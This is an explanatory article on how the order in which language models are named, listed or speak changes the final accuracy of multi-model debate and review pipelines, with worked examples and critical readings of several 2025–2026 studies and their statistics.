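# Reviewer order effects in multi-model AI pipelines: how the sequence of models changes final accuracy

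## What is a reviewer order effect?

A reviewer order effect is a change in an AI system's final answer caused only by the order in which several language models take part. The models, question and instructions stay the same, but a different model goes first or last. Developers build these multi-model systems hoping that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, or that several answers together will be more reliable than one.

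A large language model takes text and produces a continuation. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only the text in its context window, which the system supplies for each call. This text may include instructions, a question and other models' earlier outputs. If the system includes model A's answer in model B's prompt, B's output depends on that answer as well as the question, whereas B would have only the question if it went first.

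Much of the research on such systems is called "multi-agent debate", where an agent is a language model taking part in the exchange. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. In 86.1 percent of the designs, agents passed their messages on word for word. In 94.7 percent, an agent could draw on the current debate. Developers usually arrange this by adding the earlier arguments to the prompt at each step, so one model's output becomes input for the next.

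### Four ways to combine models

One example can illustrate all four arrangements. A jacket costs £80. The shop cuts the price by 25 percent and later raises the reduced price by 25 percent. What does the jacket cost now? The right answer is £75, because the price falls to £60 and then rises by a quarter of that, or £15. Suppose that models A and C, working alone, answer £75, while model B answers £80 by wrongly treating the cut and the rise as cancelling out.

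In a parallel panel, each model receives only the question, and the system takes a majority vote. The votes are £75, £80 and £75, so the panel returns £75. The order in which the computer runs the models changes neither their prompts nor the count, so a parallel vote has no speaking order. Order can still matter after the models have voted. If the three models had given three different answers, a rule such as "take the first on the list" would choose by position. Some systems also replace the vote with a judge, a further model that picks the winner. The judge in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of excessive agreement between agents, receives the debaters' answers as a list, so one answer has to come first. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) names positional bias, a preference for answers in a certain place, as one risk of relying on a single judge.

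In a round-robin debate, the models take turns, and each one receives everything the others have written so far. Suppose B opens with £80 and its argument about cancelling. C would have answered £75 alone, but may adopt £80 after reading B's confident case for it. If it does, the majority is £80, even though A still answers £75. If A opens instead and shows its working, C has one correct solution in its prompt and B, going last, has two, so the majority is £75. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) used this kind of protocol with three agents and four rounds, which makes twelve messages per question. Only the first agent's opening reply is independent of the others.

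Many debates fall between the panel and the round robin. All the models answer at once, then each receives the others' answers and revises its own. Motger and colleagues class 47.0 percent of the designs as simultaneous in this sense, 42.4 percent as sequential, and 8.0 percent as alternating between the two. Even in a simultaneous debate, the second-round prompt has to present the other answers in some order.

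In a chain, each model after the first rewrites the previous answer, and the last version is the result, without a vote. With the sequence B, C, A, the draft starts at £80 and A can correct it at the end. With A, C, B, the draft starts at £75 and B may wrongly change it to £80. If each model sees only the version immediately before its own, later models have no access to a right answer that a middle model has overwritten. Motger and colleagues describe chains as cheap and suited to gradual improvement, but prone to passing errors along.

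The fourth arrangement is a drafter with a reviewer. One model writes an answer, a second comments on it, and the drafter revises the answer or lets it stand. The reviewer's job can be very narrow. In a prompt from *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), the reviewer sees a finished answer and must answer with the single word AGREE or DISAGREE. If B drafts £80, reviewer A may object and correct the error. If A drafts £75, reviewer B may object too, and the outcome then depends on whether A gives way. Swapping the two models changes their jobs as well as their order, and a model that drafts well may not be good at finding faults. Two or more reviewers may write in turn, each seeing the earlier comments, or separately, in which case the drafter receives the comments as a list.

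The survey's percentages cover only debates. Motger and colleagues excluded designs in which feedback runs in one direction without discussion, so the percentages don't include a simple drafter and reviewer, or a chain of models that don't reply to each other.

### Naming, listing and speaking order

Studies of these systems use "order" to mean three different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

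Naming order is the order in which a prompt mentions the reviewers, whether or not they have said anything. For example, a prompt might tell a model that "reviewers A and B" or "reviewers B and A" have looked at the jacket question. The reviewers don't need to exist. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) simulated them in the prompt and exchanged no messages between models, but reversing two names still changed accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points, from 0.37 to 0.61.

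Listing order is the order in which a reader model receives finished reviews that were written independently. The three jacket answers might be listed as £75, £80, £75 or as £80, £75, £75, with their wording unchanged. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of listing order in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. Their agents first answered separately, and the researchers then arranged the answers in the next round's prompt, in one condition putting the correct ones last. Answers further down the list had more influence. A working system couldn't arrange answers this way because it doesn't know which are correct, but the experiment isolates position well because the reader receives the same texts in every condition.

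Speaking order is the order in which models write when each one sees what earlier ones wrote. Changing it changes the texts. If B opens the jacket debate, C may write a defence of £80 that it would never have written after A. Xu and colleagues distinguish their work from the listing experiments in this way, and say their comparison captures the total effect of a new order, including its later consequences for what the agents write. The result alone therefore cannot show how much of the effect comes from a message's place in the prompt and how much from its different content. To separate the two, an experimenter has to freeze the messages and rearrange them, which is a test of listing order.

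In some systems, the model that speaks first also has its review listed first in the prompt. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, had two models judge which of two answers to a question was better, first separately and then in discussion. They observed that the model leading the discussion changed its opinion less often, and named this the "Discussion Ordering Effect". The leader spoke first, but the prompt also listed its initial review first. The same study measured a separate bias caused by the order of the answers under review. Before any discussion, GPT-3.5 preferred a machine-written answer to a human-written one in 73.68 percent of cases when the machine's answer came first, and in 59.46 percent when it came second. Swapping the two answers is a useful check on a judge, but it doesn't change the order of the reviewers.

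The speaking order need not be fixed in advance. Motger and colleagues found systems that draw it at random and others in which a coordinating model picks the next speaker. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) includes a condition in which the agents agree on the order among themselves. Sequential debates are common, but according to Motger and colleagues, their designers rarely control or report the order.

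### How to describe the size of an effect

The order in which models speak can change a discussion without changing its result. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent in all six possible speaking orders. When a partisan agent spoke first, attitudes early in the debate leaned towards its side. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. The experiment measured attitudes on questions with no correct answers. Discussing order effects in systems that answer factual or mathematical questions requires four terms.

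The decision rule is how the system picks its final answer. Motger and colleagues could identify a formal rule in 97 designs, of which 46.4 percent used a majority vote and 20.6 percent continued until the agents agreed. The rule can determine whether order matters. Suppose the last round of a jacket debate runs £80 from B, £80 from C and £75 from A. A majority vote returns £80, but a system that takes the last model's answer returns £75.

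The order gap is the accuracy of the best order minus that of the worst, with the models and questions held fixed. Three different reviewers can be arranged in six orders, four in 24 and five in 120, so researchers often test only some of them. Xu and colleagues combined one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one, which allows three distinct orders, and tested the two in which the stronger model speaks first or last. Their team's full order gap may be larger than the difference between those two. When all the reviewers are copies of one model with identical instructions, reordering them changes nothing, and any difference between runs is chance. Most debate research is close to this case, since 81.5 percent of the surveyed designs used copies of a single model, though often with different roles or personas.

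The flip rate is the share of questions whose final answer changes when only the order of the models changes. It is never smaller than the difference in accuracy between the two orders, and it can be far larger because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a pipeline answers the same 100 questions under two model orders. Switching from the first order to the second changes 12 answers from wrong to right, 10 from right to wrong, and 3 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but the flip rate is 25 percent. Some of those flips may not be caused by order, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a fair test has to account for that variation.

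Influence measures how often each model's answer prevails when the two disagree. Xu and colleagues compare the answers that the stronger and weaker models give alone. They keep the questions on which these answers differ and the debate ends with one of them, about 45 percent of their questions. The stronger model's influence is the share of these questions on which the debate ends with its answer, and the weaker model's influence is the remainder. Influence does not measure accuracy, so a model can gain influence when its wrong answer prevails over a correct one.

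### Six orders with the same score

A made-up example shows how much these measures can differ. Three reviewers, P, Q and R, each judge whether ten draft answers are correct, and a majority vote decides. Working alone, each reviewer judges eight drafts correctly. All three are right about drafts 1 to 4. R is wrong about drafts 5 and 6, Q about 7 and 8, and P about 9 and 10.

The reviewers now respond in turn, and we assume that the later ones always repeat the first one's verdict. Real models don't always do this, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

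| Drafts | Orders PQR and PRQ | Orders QPR and QRP | Orders RPQ and RQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right |
| 5 and 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong | right |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right | right |
| Accuracy | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

All six orders score 80 percent, so the order gap is zero. However, putting Q first instead of P reverses the verdict on drafts 7 to 10, a flip rate of 40 percent. Swapping only the second and third reviewers changes no verdicts. Across all six orders, the verdict on six of the ten drafts depends on which model reviews first. P and Q disagree on drafts 7 to 10. On those drafts, P's influence is 100 percent when P reviews first, zero when Q does and 50 percent when R does.

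All six orders have the same average score, but the order determines the outcome for draft 9. Every order also scores lower than a parallel vote among the same three reviewers would, which the zero gap between orders doesn't show. Only one reviewer makes each mistake, so the other two would outvote it, and the vote would judge all ten drafts correctly.

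## How much does it matter which reviewer is named first?

Shehata and Li's largest two-name effect by far was the 24-point change from reversing two reviewers' names. In the remaining pairs, reversing the order changed accuracy by 1 to 10 percentage points for the two answering models that the names affected at all, and the direction varied. With three names, accuracy changed by up to 42 points, and no simple rule about which name comes first explains these changes.

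### The puzzle and the 25 line-ups

The three answering models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each received texts from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems: GAIA (questions for general AI assistants), SWE-bench (reports of faults in real software) and Multi-Challenge (conversations of several turns). Shehata and Li used these texts only as background for a puzzle they inserted themselves, and the models did not have to solve the benchmark problems. An accuracy of 0.37 "on GAIA" therefore does not measure how well a model answers GAIA's questions.

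The puzzle asks for an identification code, which the model can find only by linking three facts. In a made-up example of the same type, request 41 went to server K, server K wrote to volume 7, and volume 7 holds record R-208, so the answer is R-208. About 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of random log entries surround the facts. The newsletter alphasignalai reports in *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One* that the prompt opens with a wrong code labeled as another model's guess.

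The prompt then names the reviewers and states that they will check the answering model's output. If there are two or more, it also states that they have all agreed on the wrong code. It includes no argument for that code.

Going from one reviewer to two adds both a name and a claim of agreement to the prompt. On GAIA text, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 with no reviewers, 0.96 on average with one, and 0.43 with two. Shehata and Li attribute the drop to the number of reviewers, but the claim of agreement could account for some or all of it.

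Of the 25 line-ups, one has no reviewers, three have one name, four have two, nine have three and eight have five. Some repeat a name, such as "Claude, GPT, GPT". Each of the three answering models worked through 100 items from each of the three datasets once under every line-up, for a total of 22,500 runs. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which means they always chose the token they assigned the highest probability. Without repeated runs, the results don't show how much accuracy would have varied if the same line-up had been run again.

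Every two-name line-up pairs the answering model's own family with one of the other two families. When GPT-5.4 answers, for example, the pairs are GPT with Claude and GPT with Gemini, each in both orders.

### Two names

The reviewers barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GAIA and SWE-bench text, it scored 1.00 under every line-up. On Multi-Challenge text, it scored between 0.50 and 0.52 with or without reviewers, and reversing the order of two names moved its accuracy by at most one point. It adopted the reviewers' wrong code once in 7,500 runs. The next table therefore covers only GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

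| Answering model | Text | Other family in the pair | Accuracy, own family first | Accuracy, other family first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | Claude | 0.61 | 0.37 | +24 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | Claude | 0.31 | 0.21 | +10 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | Claude | 0.08 | 0.07 | +1 |
| Gemini | GAIA | Claude | 0.64 | 0.61 | +3 |
| Gemini | SWE-bench | Claude | 0.86 | 0.78 | +8 |
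| Gemini | Multi-Challenge | Claude | 0.55 | 0.54 | +1 |
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | Gemini | 0.37 | 0.35 | +2 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | Gemini | 0.22 | 0.19 | +3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | Gemini | 0.08 | 0.13 | −5 |
| Gemini | GAIA | GPT | 0.60 | 0.50 | +10 |
| Gemini | SWE-bench | GPT | 0.80 | 0.88 | −8 |
| Gemini | Multi-Challenge | GPT | 0.61 | 0.67 | −6 |

On average, naming the answering model's own family first raised accuracy by 3.6 points. More than half of the total gain comes from the first row, and without that row the average falls to 1.7 points.

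The effect of order depended on whether the pair included Claude. In the six pairs with Claude, accuracy was always higher when the model's own family came first, by 7.8 points on average. In the six pairs of GPT and Gemini, accuracy with that order was 0.7 points lower on average, higher in three pairs and lower in three. If models generally did better when their own family came first, the advantage should also appear in those six pairs. The results fit the narrower description that accuracy fell when the prompt named Claude first.

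Shehata and Li call this pattern the "Lead Anchor Effect", in which the first reviewer has a disproportionate influence on how strongly the whole group sways the answering model. In the current version of their preprint, they estimate the average shift from position alone at +0.007, less than one percentage point, and conclude that which reviewer comes first determines whether accuracy rises or falls.

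Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 24-point gap. Shehata and Li give it a p-value of 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, meaning that if order had no effect, a gap at least this wide would occur about seven times in 10,000. The gap is the largest of twelve, which makes a fluke more likely, but multiplying the p-value by twelve, a strict correction, still gives less than 0.01. However, the p-value matches a test for separate samples. Both sets of answers come from the same 100 items, so an item-by-item comparison would suit the design better. By the same kind of test, none of the other eleven gaps is clearly distinguishable from chance. With 100 items, two accuracies near 0.5 must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

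A judge model from a different family read each response and classified its stance towards the suggested code. On GAIA text, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong code on 48 of 100 items with Claude first and on 32 with GPT first. This difference of 16 items makes up two thirds of the 24-point gap, and other failures to return the right code make up the rest.

On SWE-bench text, the judge gave GPT-5.4's written reasoning up to 5 points, depending on how many of the three facts it cited. The average scores were almost identical, 3.55 with Claude first and 3.54 with GPT first, although accuracy was 0.21 in one order and 0.31 in the other. The order therefore seems to have had more effect on which code GPT-5.4 returned than on how much of the evidence it cited. alphasignalai cautions that these scores are a language model's rating of the text, not a measurement of the answering model's internal processing.

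The GAIA scores can't support a similar comparison, because a low score there doesn't show that the model skipped the work. With no reviewers, GPT-5.4's reasoning averaged only 1.07 on the same scale, even though all 100 answers were correct.

### Three names

Shehata and Li tested two orders for line-ups of three that name the answering model's own family twice and another family once. The other family comes either first or second, never last. With GPT-5.4 answering, for example, one comparison is "GPT, Claude, GPT" against "Claude, GPT, GPT".

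| Answering model | Text | Other family in the set | Accuracy, own family first | Accuracy, other family first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | Claude | 0.54 | 0.12 | +42 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | Claude | 0.40 | 0.22 | +18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | Claude | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Gemini | GAIA | Claude | 0.79 | 0.72 | +7 |
| Gemini | SWE-bench | Claude | 0.90 | 0.93 | −3 |
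| Gemini | Multi-Challenge | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 | +5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | Gemini | 0.33 | 0.74 | −41 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | Gemini | 0.23 | 0.27 | −4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | Gemini | 0.04 | 0.11 | −7 |
| Gemini | GAIA | GPT | 0.67 | 0.82 | −15 |
| Gemini | SWE-bench | GPT | 0.99 | 1.00 | −1 |
| Gemini | Multi-Challenge | GPT | 0.74 | 0.86 | −12 |

The two largest differences are almost equal in size but opposite in direction. On GAIA text, moving Claude from second to first cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.12, while moving Gemini from second to first raised it from 0.33 to 0.74. These gaps are far too wide to be sampling error in 100 items.

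Putting the model's own family first lowered accuracy by an average of 0.9 points across all twelve rows, but the results differed between sets. With this order, accuracy was an average of 11.5 points higher in the sets with Claude and 13.3 points lower in the sets of only GPT and Gemini, where all six differences were negative.

The sets with Claude mostly agree with the two-name results. Across both tables, accuracy was higher with Claude second than with Claude first in ten of twelve comparisons, tied in one and lower in one. The GPT and Gemini comparisons are less consistent. On GAIA text, Gemini scored 10 points higher with its own family first when there were two names, but 15 points lower when there were three. A rule learned from pairs of names may therefore fail for a longer list, even with the same families, model and puzzles.

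The three-name orders also differ in more than their first name. Unlike "GPT, Claude, GPT", "Claude, GPT, GPT" names GPT twice in a row. The experiment therefore can't show whether the change in accuracy comes from the first name, the second name, or the back-to-back repetition. The five-name line-ups provide no further order comparisons, because no two of them contain the same names in a different order.

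### A formula for social pressure

Shehata and Li explain their results with a quantity they call "Composite Social Load", which stands for the total pressure that the named reviewers put on the answering model. It is a sum with one term for each reviewer:

load = (position weight × authority × kinship) of reviewer 1 + (position weight × authority × kinship) of reviewer 2 + …

The position weight is above 0 and at most 1, and depends only on the reviewer's place in the list. A reviewer's authority is the same whichever model answers. Kinship depends on whether the reviewer and the answering model come from the same family, and Shehata and Li conclude that reviewers from the answering model's family exert more pressure.

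A second equation turns load into accuracy:

accuracy = accuracy without reviewers × e^(−(task difficulty ÷ resilience) × load)

Resilience is a property of the answering model. In the exponential form, each added unit of load removes the same proportion of the remaining accuracy. If one unit halves accuracy from 1.00 to 0.50, a second brings it to 0.25. Shehata and Li derive this form by assuming proportional decay, modelled on the psychological finding that people make less effort in larger groups. They acknowledge that the data don't rule out other forms. They also define an "Interaction Depth Limit", the smallest number of reviewers at which accuracy drops below one half.

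A made-up example shows how order affects the first equation. Suppose the first position has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5, and that authority times kinship is 2 for one reviewer and 1 for the other. Naming the reviewer with the higher product first gives a load of 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Reversing the order gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so accuracy should be higher. If the two products were equal, reversing the order would change nothing. This would explain why the same swap helps in one pair and has little effect in another.

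### Does the formula fit the scores?

The load explanation does not fit the largest order effects. Whatever the position weights are, the load from a list that mixes two names must lie between the loads from equally long lists of each name alone, so its accuracy should also lie between theirs. On GAIA text, GPT-5.4 scored 0.70 with Gemini named three times and 0.73 with GPT named three times. Every three-name mixture of the two should therefore score about the same, but "GPT, Gemini, GPT" scored 0.33.

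The mixtures of Claude and GPT fail in the same way. Three mentions of Claude gave 0.53 and three of GPT gave 0.73, but "Claude, GPT, GPT" gave 0.12 and "Claude, Claude, GPT" gave 0.18. Changing the position weights doesn't help, because the same argument applies to any weights. The combination of names has an effect that a sum of separate contributions leaves out.

Adding a reviewer sometimes raised accuracy, although the formula also implies that an extra reviewer always adds load and so lowers it. On GAIA text, GPT-5.4 scored 0.35 with "Gemini, GPT" and 0.74 with "Gemini, GPT, GPT". Gemini's average accuracy there was 0.59 with two reviewers and 0.76 with three. alphasignalai raises a similar objection using the SWE-bench averages, where GPT-5.4 recovered from 0.23 with two reviewers to 0.37 with five.

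The claim that first place has the greatest weight has a separate problem. Shehata and Li infer this weighting from GPT-5.4's results on SWE-bench text, where accuracy was 0.21 with Claude first and 0.31 with GPT first. They argue that Claude has more authority than GPT, so moving Claude to first place can increase the load only if first place has more weight than second.

This inference ignores kinship, although the formula multiplies authority by kinship. On SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 0.47 with five mentions of Claude and 0.29 with five mentions of GPT. This suggests that GPT's name influences this answering model more than Claude's does, because GPT's kinship outweighs Claude's greater authority. If the first place had more weight, accuracy should be lower with GPT first, but it was higher. Taken at face value, the formula would therefore require the second place to have more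 weight than the first.

GAIA text gives the opposite result. Five mentions of Claude brought GPT-5.4 down to 0.43, while five mentions of GPT brought it down to 0.62. Claude is therefore the heavier name there, and giving the first position more weight correctly predicts lower accuracy when Claude is first. But the formula doesn't allow the heavier name to differ between datasets, because task difficulty multiplies the whole load and so can only make all the effects larger or smaller.

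### What "authority" and "kinship" measure

Shehata and Li assume that lower accuracy means more pressure, and they say they haven't proved this. They don't measure pressure separately, so a reviewer's "authority" is just the drop in accuracy when that reviewer appears in the prompt.

Part of the ranking is based on very small drops in accuracy. Shehata and Li place Claude above Gemini because GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA text was 0.95 with Claude as the only reviewer and 0.98 with Gemini, a difference of three items in 100. The evidence for placing Claude above GPT is stronger, since Gemini's accuracy was 0.89 with Claude and 1.00 with GPT.

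The full results support Claude's high rank better than that three-item difference does. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, accuracy was lower with a list that named only Claude than with an equally long list that named only the other outside family in 17 of 18 comparisons, and equal in the remaining one. These lists contained one, three or five mentions. Many of the differences are only a few points, and the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same items.

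The reason for this is unclear. Shehata and Li think Claude's reputation leads GPT-5.4 to treat it as a more authoritative source. None of the 25 line-ups contains an invented company or an anonymous "reviewer 1", which would have shown how much the answers change with any change of wording. Outsiders could not easily run that test on the original prompts either, because the preprint's first release came without code, data or prompt templates, according to alphasignalai.

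Authority and kinship are also hard to separate, because they change together in every two-name comparison. When the prompt moves GPT to first place for GPT-5.4, it also moves Claude or Gemini out of it. The gain may come from naming a related model first or from no longer naming the other one first. If GPT-5.4 answered with two reviewers from outside families, such as Claude and Gemini, their order could change while kinship stayed constant, but the study has no such pair.

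Kinship between the model and its reviewers gives mixed results on its own. On SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 scored 0.23 with three mentions of GPT and 0.35 with three of Claude, which Shehata and Li cite as evidence that related reviewers exert more pressure. On GAIA text, it scored 0.73 with GPT and 0.53 with Claude.

### Two versions of the preprint

The preprint first appeared in May 2026, and the current version is from September. All the GAIA accuracies, including 0.37 and 0.61, are the same in both versions. The changes are mainly to the interpretation, and one corrects an error in how the text reported the tables.

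The May version reported that Gemini scored 0.50 on GAIA text with its own family named first and 0.60 with GPT named first, and concluded that Gemini trusts the GPT brand more than its own. As alphasignalai pointed out, the paper's tables gave these figures the other way round. The September version corrects the error and also reports that Gemini did worse on SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge text when its own family was named before GPT. The May version had said that every SWE-bench comparison favoured the model's own family.

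alphasignalai found a second discrepancy in the May version, which stated that Claude kept an accuracy of 1.00 in all three datasets. Its accuracy on Multi-Challenge text was about one half, even without reviewers. The September version instead bases its claim about Claude's resistance on how rarely the model adopted the wrong code. That is a better description, although a model that fails half the puzzles for other reasons leaves less room to detect an effect of the reviewers.

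Shehata and Li have also become more cautious about the effect of order. In May, they claimed that the first position has far more weight than any other and recommended naming the answering model's own family first as a defence. They cited GPT-5.4's rise from 0.22 to 0.40 on SWE-bench text when GPT replaced Claude at the head of a three-name list. By September, they attributed the effect of order to position and authority together, and wrote that neither can be estimated in isolation. This is closer to the results, but it weakens their claim that the first position has the greatest weight, since that claim depends on separating position from authority.

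### Reviewers that are always wrong

When two or more reviewers are named in the study, they all support the wrong code. An answering model that follows them always loses accuracy, so the design can't distinguish a harmful tendency to defer from a useful one. If the reviewers had all supported the right code, a stronger pull from Claude when named first might have raised accuracy, which could have reversed which naming order was better. Because the reviewers never disagree, the results also can't show whether the model would follow the first reviewer over the second if they supported different answers.

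Shehata and Li chose static prompts because live exchanges would have introduced differences in wording that are hard to control. They say their results measure how models respond to instructions about their peers, not how models influence one another in conversation. They note that results might differ at other temperature settings, and they expect later models to be more resistant.

They advise developers to put high-authority reviewers last. On their evidence, this would reduce the damage when all the reviewers are wrong, but developers usually don't know in advance when that will happen.

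## What happens when the models speak in turn?

In a live debate, the model that speaks first often has more influence on the outcome, but the effect on accuracy is much smaller. When Xu and colleagues moved a stronger model from last place to first in debates with two weaker ones, its influence rose from 58.83 to 79.84 percent, while the team's accuracy rose only from 66.43 to 68.78 percent. Other experiments suggest that the advantage of speaking first depends on which models follow and can fade in a long debate.

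### One strong model and two weak ones

Xu and colleagues built ten teams from seven models. In each team, one strong model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, debated two copies of a weaker model: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small, Ministral 14B or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Working alone, the strong models answered an average of 62.32 percent of the questions correctly, and the weak models 41.29 percent.

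The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). Xu and colleagues used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 200 randomly chosen questions from each of the others. Every team debated the same 798 questions in both orders.

The strong model spoke either first in all four rounds or last in all four, and the two copies of the weak model always spoke one after the other. The majority answer in the fourth round decided the result. Debates without a majority counted as wrong, but 99.9 percent of debates produced one. Xu and colleagues chose four rounds after a trial on 50 GPQA Diamond questions, in which further rounds changed accuracy and agreement very little.

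In the formula for influence, S and W are the answers that the strong and weak models give alone, and F is the final answer of the debate.

strong model's influence = 100 × (questions where S ≠ W and F = S) ÷ (questions where S ≠ W and F is either S or W)

Suppose S and W differ on 50 questions. The debate ends with S on 27 of them, W on 18 and a third answer on 5. Excluding those 5, the strong model's influence is 27 ÷ 45, or 60 percent, and the weak side's is 40 percent.

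Xu and colleagues take S and W from separate runs because an answer given during a debate may already reflect what other agents wrote. A model can therefore lose a disagreement without ever stating its own view. One of their examples is a question about how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key. In the debate, two copies of Flash-Lite spoke first and gave the same wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them in its first message, and all three kept that answer to the end.

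### Results on the four benchmarks

Both accuracy and influence were higher on every benchmark when the strong model went first. The table gives averages across the ten teams, in percent, with differences in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last | Difference | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.00 | 73.90 | +1.10 | 82.21 | 63.15 | +19.06 |
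| GPQA Diamond | 60.71 | 58.59 | +2.12 | 74.75 | 53.63 | +21.12 |
| SuperGPQA | 53.95 | 49.30 | +4.65 | 81.06 | 45.23 | +35.83 |
| AQuA-RAT | 85.45 | 83.95 | +1.50 | 81.35 | 73.32 | +8.03 |
| All four | 68.78 | 66.43 | +2.34 | 79.84 | 58.83 | +21.01 |

The effect was largest on SuperGPQA, where the weak side won more than half of the disagreements when it spoke first. The most extreme case paired Gemini 2.5 Flash with two copies of Flash-Lite. Flash's influence on SuperGPQA was 80.49 percent when it spoke first and 21.95 percent when it spoke last.

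Ten teams and four benchmarks give 40 matched comparisons. In all 40, the strong model had more influence when it spoke first, although in one case the difference was only 0.14 points. Accuracy was higher with the strong model first in 30 comparisons, higher with it last in eight, and equal in two. The largest difference was 9.09 points in favour of putting the strong model first and 3 points in favour of putting it last. The eight comparisons that favoured putting it last each differed by only one to six questions, so chance could explain them. On SuperGPQA, all ten teams did better with the strong model first.

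The p-values were below 0.001 for both accuracy and influence. The accuracy tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an advantage for strong-first but not for strong-last. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value, which would still be below 0.002. The overlap among the 40 comparisons is a larger concern. All ten teams answered the same questions, and five teams shared each strong model, so the comparisons provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would.

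### Why does accuracy change so little?

The averages published by Xu and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much accuracy a 21-point gain in influence should bring, which they don't estimate themselves. The influence measure covers about 45 percent of questions, or 450 out of 1,000. The strong model's answer prevails on about 265 of these when the model speaks last and about 359 when it speaks first. Moving the strong model from last to first therefore switches a net total of about 95 debates from the weak side's answer to the strong model's. If every switch replaced a wrong answer with a right one, accuracy would rise by 9.5 points.

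Many switches don't change accuracy because both answers are wrong, and some replace a right answer with a wrong one. Alone, the strong model answers about 623 of the 1,000 questions correctly and the weak model about 413. The difference of 210 can only come from questions on which they disagree, since otherwise they are both right or both wrong. If all of it falls within the 450 questions, every 100 switches should produce about 47 more correct answers. The 95 switches would then add about 44 correct answers, or 4.4 points. This estimate equals the share of the 450 questions that were switched times the accuracy gap in points, or 0.21 × 21 = 4.4.

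The actual gain was 2.3 points, about half of that, so the debates that switched were probably not typical disagreements. The strong model may defer mainly on questions where it is unsure and its own answer is less likely to be right. Some debates also end with a third answer, which affects accuracy but not influence. Order could also change the result on questions where both sides would have given the same answer alone. The averages don't show how much each of these contributes.

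These figures give a rough minimum for the flip rate, which Xu and colleagues don't report. If a net 95 of 1,000 debates switch sides, the order changes the final answer to at least 9.5 percent of questions, about four times the difference in accuracy. The estimate assumes that the influence measure covers the same share of questions in both orders, and Xu and colleagues describe this share as broadly stable.

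### Does a larger gap in ability reduce the effect?

A more capable model keeps more of its influence when it speaks last. Xu and colleagues tested this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors relate to an outcome:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × first + b₂ × gap + b₃ × first × gap + differences between teams and benchmarks

The outcome is either influence or accuracy. "First" is 1 if the strong model goes first and 0 if it goes last. "Gap" is the strong model's lead over the weak one in standalone accuracy, minus the average lead of about 21 points. Therefore, b₁ is the effect of order when the lead is average, and b₃ is how that effect changes as the lead grows.

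| Coefficient | Influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, strong model first | 21.01 | 2.34 |
| b₂, each extra point of gap when strong speaks last | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| b₃, change in the order effect per point of gap | −0.39 | 0.05 (p = 0.50) |

Speaking first adds about 25 points of influence when the gap is 11 points and about 17 when the gap is 31. The regression shows no clear change in the order effect on accuracy as the gap grows.

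These two results are compatible, because a larger gap makes each switch more valuable. Of the two strong models, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.04 percent alone and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.60 percent. Fewer debates switched to Gemini 3 Flash's answer than to Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but Gemini 3 Flash's answer was more often right. Speaking first raised Gemini 3 Flash's influence by 17.3 points and its teams' accuracy by 2.8 points, averaged over its five teams and the four benchmarks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, influence rose by 24.7 points and team accuracy by 1.9 points.

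Order also affected whether the debate did better than the strong model alone. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.04 percent alone, while teams that included it averaged 74.1 percent when it spoke first and 71.2 percent when it spoke last. The shortfall when it spoke last is under one point, too small to show that the debate did harm. Teams with Gemini 2.5 Flash beat its standalone score by at least nine points in either order. However, the comparison with a single answer isn't entirely fair, because the strong model gets four chances to respond in the debate.

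### First place or an early majority?

Xu and colleagues call their result a "first-speaker bias", but they never placed the strong model in the middle. When it moves from first to last, it both loses the opening message and has to read two messages from copies of the same weak model before giving its first answer. In the middle, it would have read only one. If its influence there were almost as high as in first place, its lower influence in last place would be due to facing two opponents who agree rather than to losing the opening message.

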